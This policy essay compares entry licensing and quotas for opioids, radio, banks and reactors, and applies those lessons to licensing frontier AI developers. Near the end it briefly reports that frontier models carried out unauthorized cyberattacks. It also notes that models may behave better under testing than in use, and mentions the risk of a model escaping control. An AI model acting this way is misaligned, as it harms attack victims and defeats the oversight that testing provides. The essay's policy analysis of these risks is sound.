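Manufacturers need to know their quotas before they can schedule production, but GAO reported in 2015 that the DEA had missed its own deadlines for setting them in every year from 2001 through 2014. Some manufacturers blamed shortages on late quota decisions. GAO could not confirm this, partly because it did not trust the DEA's data.

The delays have continued. The DEA published its 2026 limits on January 5, 35 days after the legal deadline (Anson, 2026, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*). Companies also report that they get only part of their usual quota in January and have to apply for more during the year. In 2024 the agency tried releasing most purchase quotas quarterly, but gave up within months after delays threatened the supply of morphine.

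The DEA has also made the system more complicated. Before 2023 it already made about 4,000 decisions a year on quotas for individual factories. It then formally divided those quotas by purpose, such as commercial sale, product development and packaging. In May 2026 it proposed splitting three of the categories again, between domestic use and export. The agency wants a clearer picture of domestic needs, but Brookings points out that it could ask companies to report exports without setting a separate limit on them. Each additional quota could also be issued late or set too low.

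The DEA has a stronger defense on hospital injections. Manufacturers and doctors complained that it had proposed lower 2026 limits for fentanyl, hydromorphone and morphine while injections of all three were in shortage. The DEA replied that opioid injections use less than 5 percent of the relevant national limits, so a shortage of them does not usually require a higher limit. It also raised the morphine limit above the level it had proposed. An injection manufacturer can still run short if its own purchase quota arrives late, even when the national limit is high enough.

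The hydromorphone limit turned out to be too low. Exports rose by 142 percent, hospital injections ran short, and the DEA raised the limit late in 2026 at manufacturers' request. *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027* (Anson, 2026) reports that the agency proposed to keep the increase for 2027, which would put that year's quota 20.8 percent above the original 2026 figure. The agency can raise a limit when companies ask, but it doesn't often do so. Brookings found that, of the 383 national limits the agency set from 2021 through 2025, it changed only 20 during the year, and six of those changes were cuts.

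Quotas may not be the reason some patients can't fill an oxycodone prescription. In January 2026 the FDA listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Wholesalers also limit how much pharmacies can order, and the DEA does not set those limits. Pharmacists and patients told the DEA that wholesalers had limited orders since the legal settlements over opioids, and that pharmacies were afraid to order more in case a wholesaler cut them off.

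### Did few manufacturers mean less diversion?

The case for having few manufacturers is that the DEA can watch ten factories more closely than a hundred. This may well have kept theft from factories low, though there is no comparable country with many bulk makers to test it against. But having few bulk makers did nothing to stop most of the diversion in the opioid epidemic, which happened further along, when doctors prescribed too freely, pharmacies filled suspicious prescriptions and patients sold or shared their pills.

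The quotas didn't stop opioids from being diverted to illegal use. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the DEA had raised the limit on oxycodone production by more than 400 percent between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were climbing. This happened partly because the DEA relies heavily on past sales to estimate demand, and a pill that a clinic prescribed to a drug dealer counted as a sale like any other. Diversion could therefore raise the next year's limit. During a shortage, the same method can lower the limit, because sales fall when the drug is unavailable and the DEA may conclude that patients need less of it.

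In 2018 Congress told the DEA to estimate the diversion of five opioids and reduce their quotas accordingly. The agency looks for signs of diversion in prescription records, such as patients who visit several doctors or pay cash. Critics answered that people also change doctors when one retires and pay cash when they lose their insurance. The DEA says such legitimate prescriptions are too few to affect its estimate much.

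Anson reports that the DEA has cut most opioid quotas by about 70 percent since 2015. But prescriptions peaked in 2012, and the inspector general dates the first large cut in the oxycodone limit to 2017. Brookings attributes most of the decline in prescriptions to state databases that let doctors check a patient's prescriptions, federal prescribing advice issued in 2016, insurers' limits, and prosecutions of clinics that sold prescriptions. The order of events supports this. Quotas may have sped up the decline, but they mostly followed it. Quotas still lag, since the FDA expects medical use of these opioids to fall by almost 10 percent in 2027 and the DEA has proposed cuts of less than 1 percent for most of them.

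Illicit fentanyl kept overdose deaths rising after opioid prescriptions fell. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,100 in 2013 to about 74,000 in 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Patients told the DEA that smaller quotas were pushing people in pain toward illegal pills. We can't tell from their letters how often this happens, and most deaths may involve people who would have used illegal drugs anyway.

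The 2018 law also requires the DEA to consider overdose deaths related to each of the five opioids, including fentanyl, when it estimates diversion. Drug companies complained that the available data do not reliably separate deaths caused by legal products from those caused by illicit ones. If the agency counts deaths from illicit fentanyl, it may cut the quotas of companies that had nothing to do with those deaths. Illicit producers have no quota, so lowering quotas does not limit their output, and they are much harder to find than a registered factory.

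## Can a regulator limit entry to an activity it cannot see?

A regulator can limit the number of producers only if it can find those who ignore the limit. The DEA can track a registered factory's opioids gram by gram, but it has no records on an illegal laboratory. Reactors, radio stations and banks are easier to find than drug laboratories, for different reasons.

### Stations and banks have to reach the public

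An unlicensed radio station can't hide its signal without losing its listeners. FCC vehicles measure the direction a signal comes from, and bearings taken from two places cross at the transmitter. Congress increased the penalties and the FCC's powers in the PIRATE Act of 2020, and Radio World reports that the FCC used money from the act to buy six more of the vehicles.

The FCC finds pirate radio stations more easily than it stops them. According to its *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026), it issued six final fines in fiscal 2025, proposed ten more and settled three cases. The six fines came to about $3.55 million, two thirds of it from one operator in North Miami. In the settlements, three operators paid $26,000 between them and agreed to pay another $969,000 if they broke the terms. The small payments suggest that many operators could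 not pay a large fine. The FCC also sent 28 warnings to owners of buildings that housed stations, because pirates often go quiet for a while and then return.

An unlicensed bank can't hide from its customers either, because it has to advertise to strangers, and any of them can report it. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to take deposits from people other than one's own officers, agents and employees without government authorization and examination, with a maximum penalty of a $5,000 fine and five years in prison.

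Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes warnings about firms that offer financial services without permission. Its *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025) reports 2,286 warnings in 2023 and 2,240 in 2024. Its *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026) gives 2,329 for 2025, about two thirds of them for crypto businesses and promotions. These counts cover all kinds of financial firm, not only those that take deposits. They show that the FCA can see offers made to the public, but the steady total suggests that warnings have not reduced the number of offers. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also publishes warnings, and its *Unauthorized Banking* (2005) lists every unauthorized bank it had named since 1996.

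### A hidden reactor in Syria

A company could hardly run a power reactor in secret, because the reactor would need a large site, cooling and a connection to the grid. A weapons program is harder to detect, since it has no customers.

In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the public had not known about, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Syria leveled the site and never fully answered questions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, a new government let the agency's inspectors in. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports that in September 2026 the agency confirmed that the building was an unfinished reactor and that there were about 73 metric tons of uranium metal at a connected location, 55 of them in fuel rods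 made in Syria. The origin of the uranium was still unsettled when Britain's delegate addressed the agency's board that month (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*).

Israel found the building without Syria's permission, so outsiders can detect a reactor site. But inspectors needed access to establish what the building was and account for the fuel, so it took them 19 years.

Inspectors compare the fuel at sites that governments declare with the operator's accounts. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The accounts become unreliable once the checks stop. Before the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. By September 2026 inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites, and nobody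 outside Iran could say how much was left. The IAEA (2026) had told Iran in January that the agency could not rule out diversion without declarations and access.

### Drug laboratories and their chemicals

Police find illegal laboratories through the physical traces they leave. According to the EUDA's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), from the European Union's drugs agency, EU countries dismantled these laboratories in 2024:

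| Drug | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| Methamphetamine | 252 |
| Amphetamine | 110 |
| Synthetic cathinones (stimulants) | 63 |
| MDMA | 59 |

They also found 237 dump sites for production waste. Nobody knows how many laboratories they missed. Czechia accounted for 184 of the methamphetamine laboratories, but the number of laboratories is a poor measure of output, since one large site can make more than many small ones.

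The number of illegal producers caught can also fall without a fall in supply. Seizures of methamphetamine laboratories in the United States have dropped steeply because American producers could not match the quantity or quality of the drug from Mexico, according to the DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025). Production had moved to Mexico, beyond the reach of American police. The DEA still seized 50,575 kilograms of methamphetamine in 2024, and its samples averaged about 95 percent purity.

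Governments also watch precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. After several precursors came under international control, EU seizures of precursors fell from 178 metric tons in 2023 to 64 in 2024. Producers had already begun switching to other chemicals, and Spain has since reported seizing two tons of new, uncontrolled substitutes. Mexican producers also switched to less restricted chemicals. The European Commission has proposed letting regulators ban whole families of related chemicals, which would make switching harder but also affect more legal uses of chemicals.

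### When a limit can hold

A small model shows why hiding has to be expensive. Suppose that operating without a license would earn a producer G, that hiding costs H, and that the regulator catches the producer with probability p and imposes a loss of L. The producer stays out if H + pL is greater than G, which means that

p > (G − H)/L

If an unlicensed operator stands to gain 100 and would lose 400 if caught, and hiding costs nothing, the regulator has to catch more than a quarter of offenders to deter them. If hiding costs 80, it has to catch only more than one in twenty. Hiding is costly for a pirate station because broadcasting quietly loses listeners, whereas a laboratory in another country can hide at little cost, and its owner may never suffer that loss.

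The regulator and the producer can also respond to each other. A bigger enforcement budget won't help much if a producer can undo $10,000 worth of searching for $1,000, so detection must cost less than concealment.

The regulator must also watch something the producer can't do without. A nuclear reactor needs nuclear fuel, so tracking fuel is useful even if someone hides the building. Methamphetamine can be made from different precursors, so controlling a single chemical mostly leads producers to switch recipes.

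### What a large training run reveals

A company that trains an AI model in private sends out no radio signal and needs no depositors. Until it releases the model, outsiders can see only the inputs, mainly chips, electricity and buildings.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 32,000 chips and 48 megawatts, roughly the average power use of 40,000 American homes. The chip maker, the power company and the local planning office would all know about a site that large. But a data center that trains a model looks much the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. As with the Syrian building, an outsider needs access to establish what the site is for.

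The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a full oversight regime as one that tracks and licenses the hardware, the creation of models and their release. It concludes that existing American law can't provide such a regime. Proposals and laws have mostly relied on thresholds for training compute or spending instead:

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do |
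|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet extra safety duties |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Report serious safety incidents to the state |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training, security measures and test results to the Commerce Department |
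| ATOMIC Act (House bill, 2026) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or $2 billion invested in AI over five years | Have models tested for nuclear risks in Energy Department laboratories |

None of these is a license to train. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the source for the details of the ATOMIC Act, gives the compute threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second. The threshold is probably 10²⁶ operations in total, since no data center comes near that speed. Companies that have probably used that much compute include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

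Governments therefore learn about training runs mostly from developers, who add up their own compute and report it. Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department more information for about a year, under a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry. The department had mainly used that power for occasional surveys and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

Commerce also licenses exports of advanced chips to China, so it sees some of the chip trade, but sales between American companies need no export license. It could learn more by requiring chip makers and data centers to report who buys or rents large numbers of chips. Like the DEA's records of legal drug sales, these reports would miss anything smuggled.

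A spending threshold is a useful check because a company's accounts are harder to disguise than what its computers are used for. It will still miss a developer that does something dangerous while spending less than the threshold.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an almost threefold reduction each year. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly reduction of between about fivefold and less than twofold.

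The table shows the effect on a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming the same chips and 90 days as before. The sixfold rate is slightly faster than the fast end of that interval.

| Years later | FLOP at threefold a year | Chips | Megawatts | FLOP at sixfold a year | Chips | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 48 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 48 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 16 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 8 |
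| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.8 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 |

The compute needed to train a new model with the same abilities would drop below the American thresholds almost at once. It would drop below the European one after about 25 months if it fell threefold a year, or 15 months if it fell sixfold. Faster chips would further shrink the site needed for training.

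These figures are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the compute needed after two years runs from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a more than eightfold range. The data stop in 2023, and they measure how well models predict text, which may not track the abilities that regulators worry about. Some improvements may also work well only in large models, so small developers may benefit less than average. Training compute also leaves out what a model can gain from more computation each time someone uses it.

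The threshold also becomes too strict as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, because more companies cross 10²⁶ FLOP, including some whose models are no longer unusual. A regulator that wants to cover a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering the number, which brings in smaller developers and gives them a fixed compliance cost. Covering only the leading developers requires raising it, so one number can't serve both aims for long. The EU's law at least lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law.

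### Models that need less visible compute

A developer could spread a training run over several smaller sites. A law that counts total compute would still apply, but each site would attract less attention. Hiding a run this way makes it slower and more expensive, because the sites have to exchange a great deal of data during training. Someone would still have to buy or rent at least as many chips.

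Learning from another model's answers is a more serious problem because it reduces the compute a developer needs. The developer asks an existing model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the replies, so the new model benefits from compute that somebody else paid for. Andrew Caprio, an aide to the ATOMIC Act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, told the Deseret News that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with American models, using "millions and millions of questions". He is describing a disputed practice from outside the company, so his account does not show how much DeepSeek gained. The company answering the questions is better placed than the government to detect this copying. It can look for unusual accounts and cut them off, though a copier can disguise its questions as ordinary use.

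A newcomer can skip most of the training by adapting an open-weight model, which usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. American export controls generally don't cover software that anyone can download, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A government could set conditions before a model is released, much as the FCC approves a radio before anyone sells it, but it can't recall the copies afterwards.

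### How far behind are small developers?

The newest and most capable models may still need a very large amount of compute, because the biggest developers can also use efficiency gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones. A small company that matches last year's best model with a tenth of the compute is still behind this year's best.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the gap. Suppose the leaders multiply their training compute by c each year, efficiency improves by a factor of g, and a smaller developer always uses 1/k as much compute as the leaders. The leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of cg a year, so the smaller developer is behind by

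ln k / ln(cg) years

If the leaders' compute grows fourfold and efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer with 1 percent of the leaders' compute is about 22 months behind. If efficiency improves sixfold, it is about 17 months behind. At the threefold rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute is about 11 months behind.

The calculation assumes that the small developer uses equally good methods but learns nothing from the leaders' models. The developer will be closer behind if it can copy those models' answers or start from open weights, and further behind if the leaders keep their best methods secret.

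Whether 22 months is enough depends on what the regulator wants to limit. A rule about who may build the newest models could hold for as long as those models need tens of thousands of chips. A rule meant to limit a dangerous ability to a few developers could hold for about two years, until developers with a hundredth of the compute could reproduce it. The government could use that time to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defenses. After that, it would have to find developers who might each need only a few hundred chips.

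## Which features of these regimes carry over to AI?

A regulator that can find AI developers still has to decide what to demand of them. The older regimes have eight features it could copy. Some limited the number of producers, and others made a field with few producers safer or easier to supervise.

| Feature | Regime that used it | How long it held | What wore it away | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
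| Number test | Bank charters, bulk drug makers | Strict for banks from 1935 to 1961; still law for drugs | Officials who approved newcomers more freely | A cap on how many companies may train frontier models |
| Exclusive right | Broadcasting and mobile licenses | Since 1927; only two mobile carriers per area until the 1990s | Cable, satellites and newly opened frequencies | Reserved chips or computing capacity |
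| Production quota | Opioids and stimulants | Still in force | Illicit fentanyl, which no quota covers | A yearly ceiling on training compute |
| Fixed compliance cost | Reactors | Since the 1960s | Faster reviews, from 2026 | Testing, audits and security |
| Rents that reward caution | Banks | 1930s to 1970s | Inflation and money market funds | Profits a developer would lose with its license |
| Standard design | French reactors | 1970s to 1990s | Redesigns and a gap in orders | Many products built on a few models |
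| Treaty cover | Controlled drugs | Since 1967 in the United States | Laboratories abroad and new precursors | No comparable treaty |
| Perimeter without close substitutes | Bank deposits | 1930s to 1970s | Money market funds | Weak, because of open-weight and foreign models |

### Compliance costs and training budgets

Proving that a reactor was safe cost a great deal relative to the maker's expected sales. For frontier AI, the cost of proving safety would probably be relatively smaller, because training is so expensive. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) puts the largest training investment of 2017 at $600,000 and the cost of the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million. If the trend holds, a single model will cost $1 billion by 2027.

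If a rule required testing, documentation and audits that cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would burden small developers most.

| Yearly spending on AI development | Compliance cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 200% |
| $100 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 2% |
| $3.3 billion | 0.6% |

The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would begin at roughly the level of spending in the last row. In the model from the first section, a 0.6 percent increase in fixed cost reduces the number of firms a market has room for from five to 4.98. The number of leading developers therefore depends on who can pay for training, and a compliance cost of this size would mostly remove small companies.

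The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use Falcon as an example of a small project in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They estimate that Falcon, one of the most capable open-weight models when they wrote, cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days. Renting one chip cost between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour, which puts the total between $800,000 and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore assumes a price near the bottom of the range. Even at the top, a $20 million rule would have cost more than eight times as much as the training.

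A government can avoid this by exempting small developers or by subsidizing their compliance, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest. An exemption is safe only while small developers can't build anything dangerous, and that becomes less certain as training gets more efficient.

Delay could matter more than testing costs. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, a six-month review would cost its developer $500 million in sales, or 25 times the testing budget above. A leader loses more than a newcomer, but it has other models to sell in the meantime. A newcomer funded by investors may run out of money before the review ends.

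### Scarce frequencies and scarce chips

Radio licenses are exclusive because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, which AI training runs do not. A chip that one company buys is unavailable to its rivals, but factories can make more next year, whereas nobody can make more of the low radio frequencies that pass through walls. If a government gave a few companies exclusive rights to chips, it would create a scarcity that manufacturing would otherwise relieve.

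The United States already limits who may buy advanced chips abroad, but some restricted chips get through anyway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, helped provide restricted Nvidia chips to China. It also reports that members of both parties in Congress are pressing for stricter export controls.

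In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, uses the history of spectrum licensing to argue against licensing AI. He says the FCC meant broadcast licenses to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry got the duties attached to them weakened or removed. License holders, he says, acquired economic power and used it to gain political power.

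His argument applies best to exclusive licenses. If every developer that passes a safety test can get a license, the license creates no scarcity rent, and its holders have less to defend.

Proposals for licensing AI mostly take this form. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how the government could license each stage separately. Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. None of these licenses would depend on how many other companies already had one. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, still warns that complex or overbroad rules could lock in a few powerful companies.

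A test for how many producers to license would be harder to apply to AI than to drugs. The DEA can compare the capacity of ten factories with the country's medical needs. An AI regulator would have to weigh the danger of a race among many developers against the power that a few would hold, and nobody has a reliable measure of either.

A production quota has a similar problem. Each dose of a drug uses up part of the quota, but a developer can train a model once and then serve millions of customers with copies. A yearly ceiling on training compute would therefore limit the size or number of new models without limiting how widely people use them. If the regulator divided the ceiling according to past use, as the DEA divides drug quotas according to past sales, it would favor the leading developers. Efficiency gains would also make the ceiling less restrictive every year.

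### What a developer has to lose

The risk of losing a valuable charter gave banks a reason to be careful. AI developers face less of that risk. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the developer may stay solvent, so the government would have to impose the loss.

The fines in the FRONTIER Act are too small to do this. According to PolicyRisk, a developer that violates an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in $10 million in about 18 hours. Suspending all its sales for 30 days would cost it about $410 million in revenue.

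A suspension deters only if the government is willing to order one. It would also cut off the developer's customers, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market. If two or three developers supplied most of the economy, suspending one might be as hard as closing one of Canada's largest banks in 1932. Limiting entry could therefore make the threat to take away a license less believable, even as it made the license more valuable.

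A regulator could more easily threaten to delay approval of new products, as in drug regulation, than to close a company. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's trust for its next application. AI models probably go out of date faster than drugs. If half of a developer's revenue next year will come from models that still need approval, a three-month delay to all of them costs it an eighth of the year's revenue.

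However, a race could make either threat ineffective. A developer may believe that whoever first builds a far more capable model will take most of the market. It could then gain more than all its present profits by skipping safety tests, and keeping newcomers out would not make that prize smaller. Having fewer rivals might reduce the pressure to hurry, but the evidence that charter value restrains risk comes from banks, which had no such prize to win.

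### One model behind many products

Because France built its reactors to standard designs, the same pipe flaw appeared in many of them. AI already has a similar weakness because thousands of applications can run on one model. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a security hole in that model exposes all of them, and that licensing would make the problem worse by leaving fewer models to choose from.

They also worry that many organizations will make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose five employers use different tools to screen job applicants, and each tool wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the tools' mistakes are unrelated, only one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five employers. If the employers share a tool, they all reject the same one in ten.

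A flaw common to many copies of an AI model is easier to fix than one common to many reactors. EDF spread its pipe repairs over about two years. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update it for every customer at once, but it can't update open-weight copies that other people run.

A standard design also helps a regulator learn, because evidence from one reactor applies to the next. AI regulators may get less of this benefit. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators can pool results from thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. AI developers and their customers keep retraining models and connecting them to other software, so a test of one version may reveal little about another, and two products that share a flaw can still need separate tests.

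### Substitutes outside the perimeter

Open-weight models could take customers from licensed developers, as money market funds took savers from banks. Wheeler compares these models to pirate radio and recalls that the FCC shut down a station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. He also cites a leaked email in which a Google employee warned that one person with a powerful laptop could now do experiments that used to take a major research organization.

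The email overstates how easy entry is, if entry means building a frontier model. A person with a laptop can adapt a model someone else trained, but can't train one that matches the leading models. Wheeler himself described open-weight models in 2024 as smaller and less powerful, though good enough for many uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on falling training costs. They note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 each year. They conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most. This fits the calculation in the previous section, in which a developer with 1 percent of the leaders' compute was 17 to 22 months behind.

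Money market funds had no such lag. If most customers are satisfied with last year's abilities, open-weight models will compete away the profits that are supposed to make licensed developers careful, even though these models never catch up. But because of the lag, the perimeter could still delay the spread of the newest dangerous abilities.

Foreign developers fall outside a licensing regime for a different reason. A government can make foreign companies meet its rules before they sell to its residents, as it does with drugs, but it can't control what they train at home. No treaty requires other governments to license AI developers, as one does for drug producers.

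Carpenter and Ezell expect countries with lower compliance costs to attract laboratories and data centers. They consider common rules far more important for AI than for medicines because AI's harms can spread across borders. But they point out that countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States did, then moved toward the American standard.

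### Is a new model like a new drug?

Several proposals would require government approval before companies release AI models. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Salvador's version follows how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need authorization before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show compliance with each one.

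Drug approval works partly because regulators know what to look for. If none of 3,000 patients develops liver damage, for example, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. AI testers can't do a similar calculation for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in actual use.

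An approval system needs more than a good test, because someone has to check that companies keep their promises. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study the drugs further. Bank supervision is much more intensive. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody supervises AI developers that closely.

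Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. The FDA began in 1906 with the power to remove bad products but not to block most new ones. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, according to Salvador, and the next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness. An AI regulator could likewise start with reporting and gain stronger powers as testing improves. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this would be too slow if the first disaster were much worse than the one in 1937.

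Carpenter and Ezell, like Salvador, observe that approval would be easier with few developers, which is also the argument for having few drug factories. In the older fields, licensing often limited the number of producers. In AI, the cost of training may limit the number of developers first, and that may make licensing practical.

### Should frontier developers need a license?

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might burden developers more than the risks of existing models justified. They thought it would be warranted for the highest-risk activities if other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. Even then, licensing only the release of models might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use a dangerous model internally without ever selling it.

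The Federal Select Agent Program, which covers people who hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, is a useful precedent. Most holders must register, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. These rules concern safety and security, not how many laboratories there should be.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing on safety grounds as well as competitive ones. They argue that a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofit organizations would find more flaws than a few licensed companies could. They cite computer security, where experience favors dealing with weaknesses openly. The comparison works for flaws that a developer can fix once somebody reports them, but less well for a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, because publishing the problem doesn't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

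Wheeler wants a new agency and binding standards for everyone who offers AI, rather than licenses for a few large companies. He cites the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, which had to meet FCC limits on its radio signal although its owner needed no license. Such standards suit ordinary harms like fraud and discrimination better than licenses do, because small developers can cause those harms too. They are less suited to an AI capability that could do enormous damage the first time someone misuses it.

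The Associated Press reports that frontier models have since carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. This makes the risks that Anderljung and colleagues described more concrete, but it doesn't strengthen the case for keeping newcomers out, because frontier models come from leading companies, which would probably be the first to get licenses. License conditions, such as better isolation during tests, might have prevented the attacks, but having fewer developers would not have.

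### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court let the government choose among broadcasters because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Software has no such limit, so an AI license would need a different justification if the courts treat models or their answers as speech.

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher expect courts to protect as speech the algorithms developers use for training, but not the trained parameters, called weights. Both work at organizations concerned with AI risk and support restrictions on dangerous models. They rely on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license for his encryption program. A federal court treated his source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but the appeals court did not extend that reasoning to object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher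 think weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. The case produced no binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

If a court does find that a license restricts speech, the license can still survive. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for in such schemes:

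- clear standards for approval
- a prompt decision
- a right to go to court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A safety test can meet these conditions, but a test based on the number of existing licensees probably could not, because an applicant can't control how many others were licensed first.

What the government must prove depends on what the rule targets. A rule that applies whatever the model says must be substantially related to an important government interest. A rule against certain content, such as instructions for biological weapons, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this stricter test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the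 groups were about to attack. They expect courts to find the danger of a model escaping human control more speculative than the danger of people using it to make weapons.

If the government classified research on training methods, newcomers could no longer learn from published work, so the rule might restrict entry more than a license would. But secrecy rules would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm to stop publication. It failed to do so in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971. A district court blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

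An agency also can't create a licensing regime by itself. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic importance, so Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. They add that the normal process for writing regulations may be too slow for AI.

### American law in December 2026

No American law requires a license to train or release a frontier model. Vetting of new models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The accord that Trump signed in September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia is also voluntary, and it relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety.

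California and New York have passed laws requiring safety disclosures and incident reports, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These laws add compliance costs but do not let officials refuse entry to new companies.

The FRONTIER Act would add federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

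Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and have independent auditors check each year that they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether the plan is good enough. The Commerce Department would license the verification organizations, not the developers.

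Because the duties grow with the developer's size, the bill should restrict entry less than a uniform rule would. The opinion article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes a different barrier, a shortage of licensed organizations. It gives the example of a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, which has the same effect as a ban. A company that had just grown into the top tier could find the few licensed organizations already busy with its larger rivals. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office examine the market for these organizations every year, but finding a shortage would not end it.

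The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. PolicyRisk defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Officials could use this power to stop a company already in the market, but not to turn away a newcomer because there were already enough developers.

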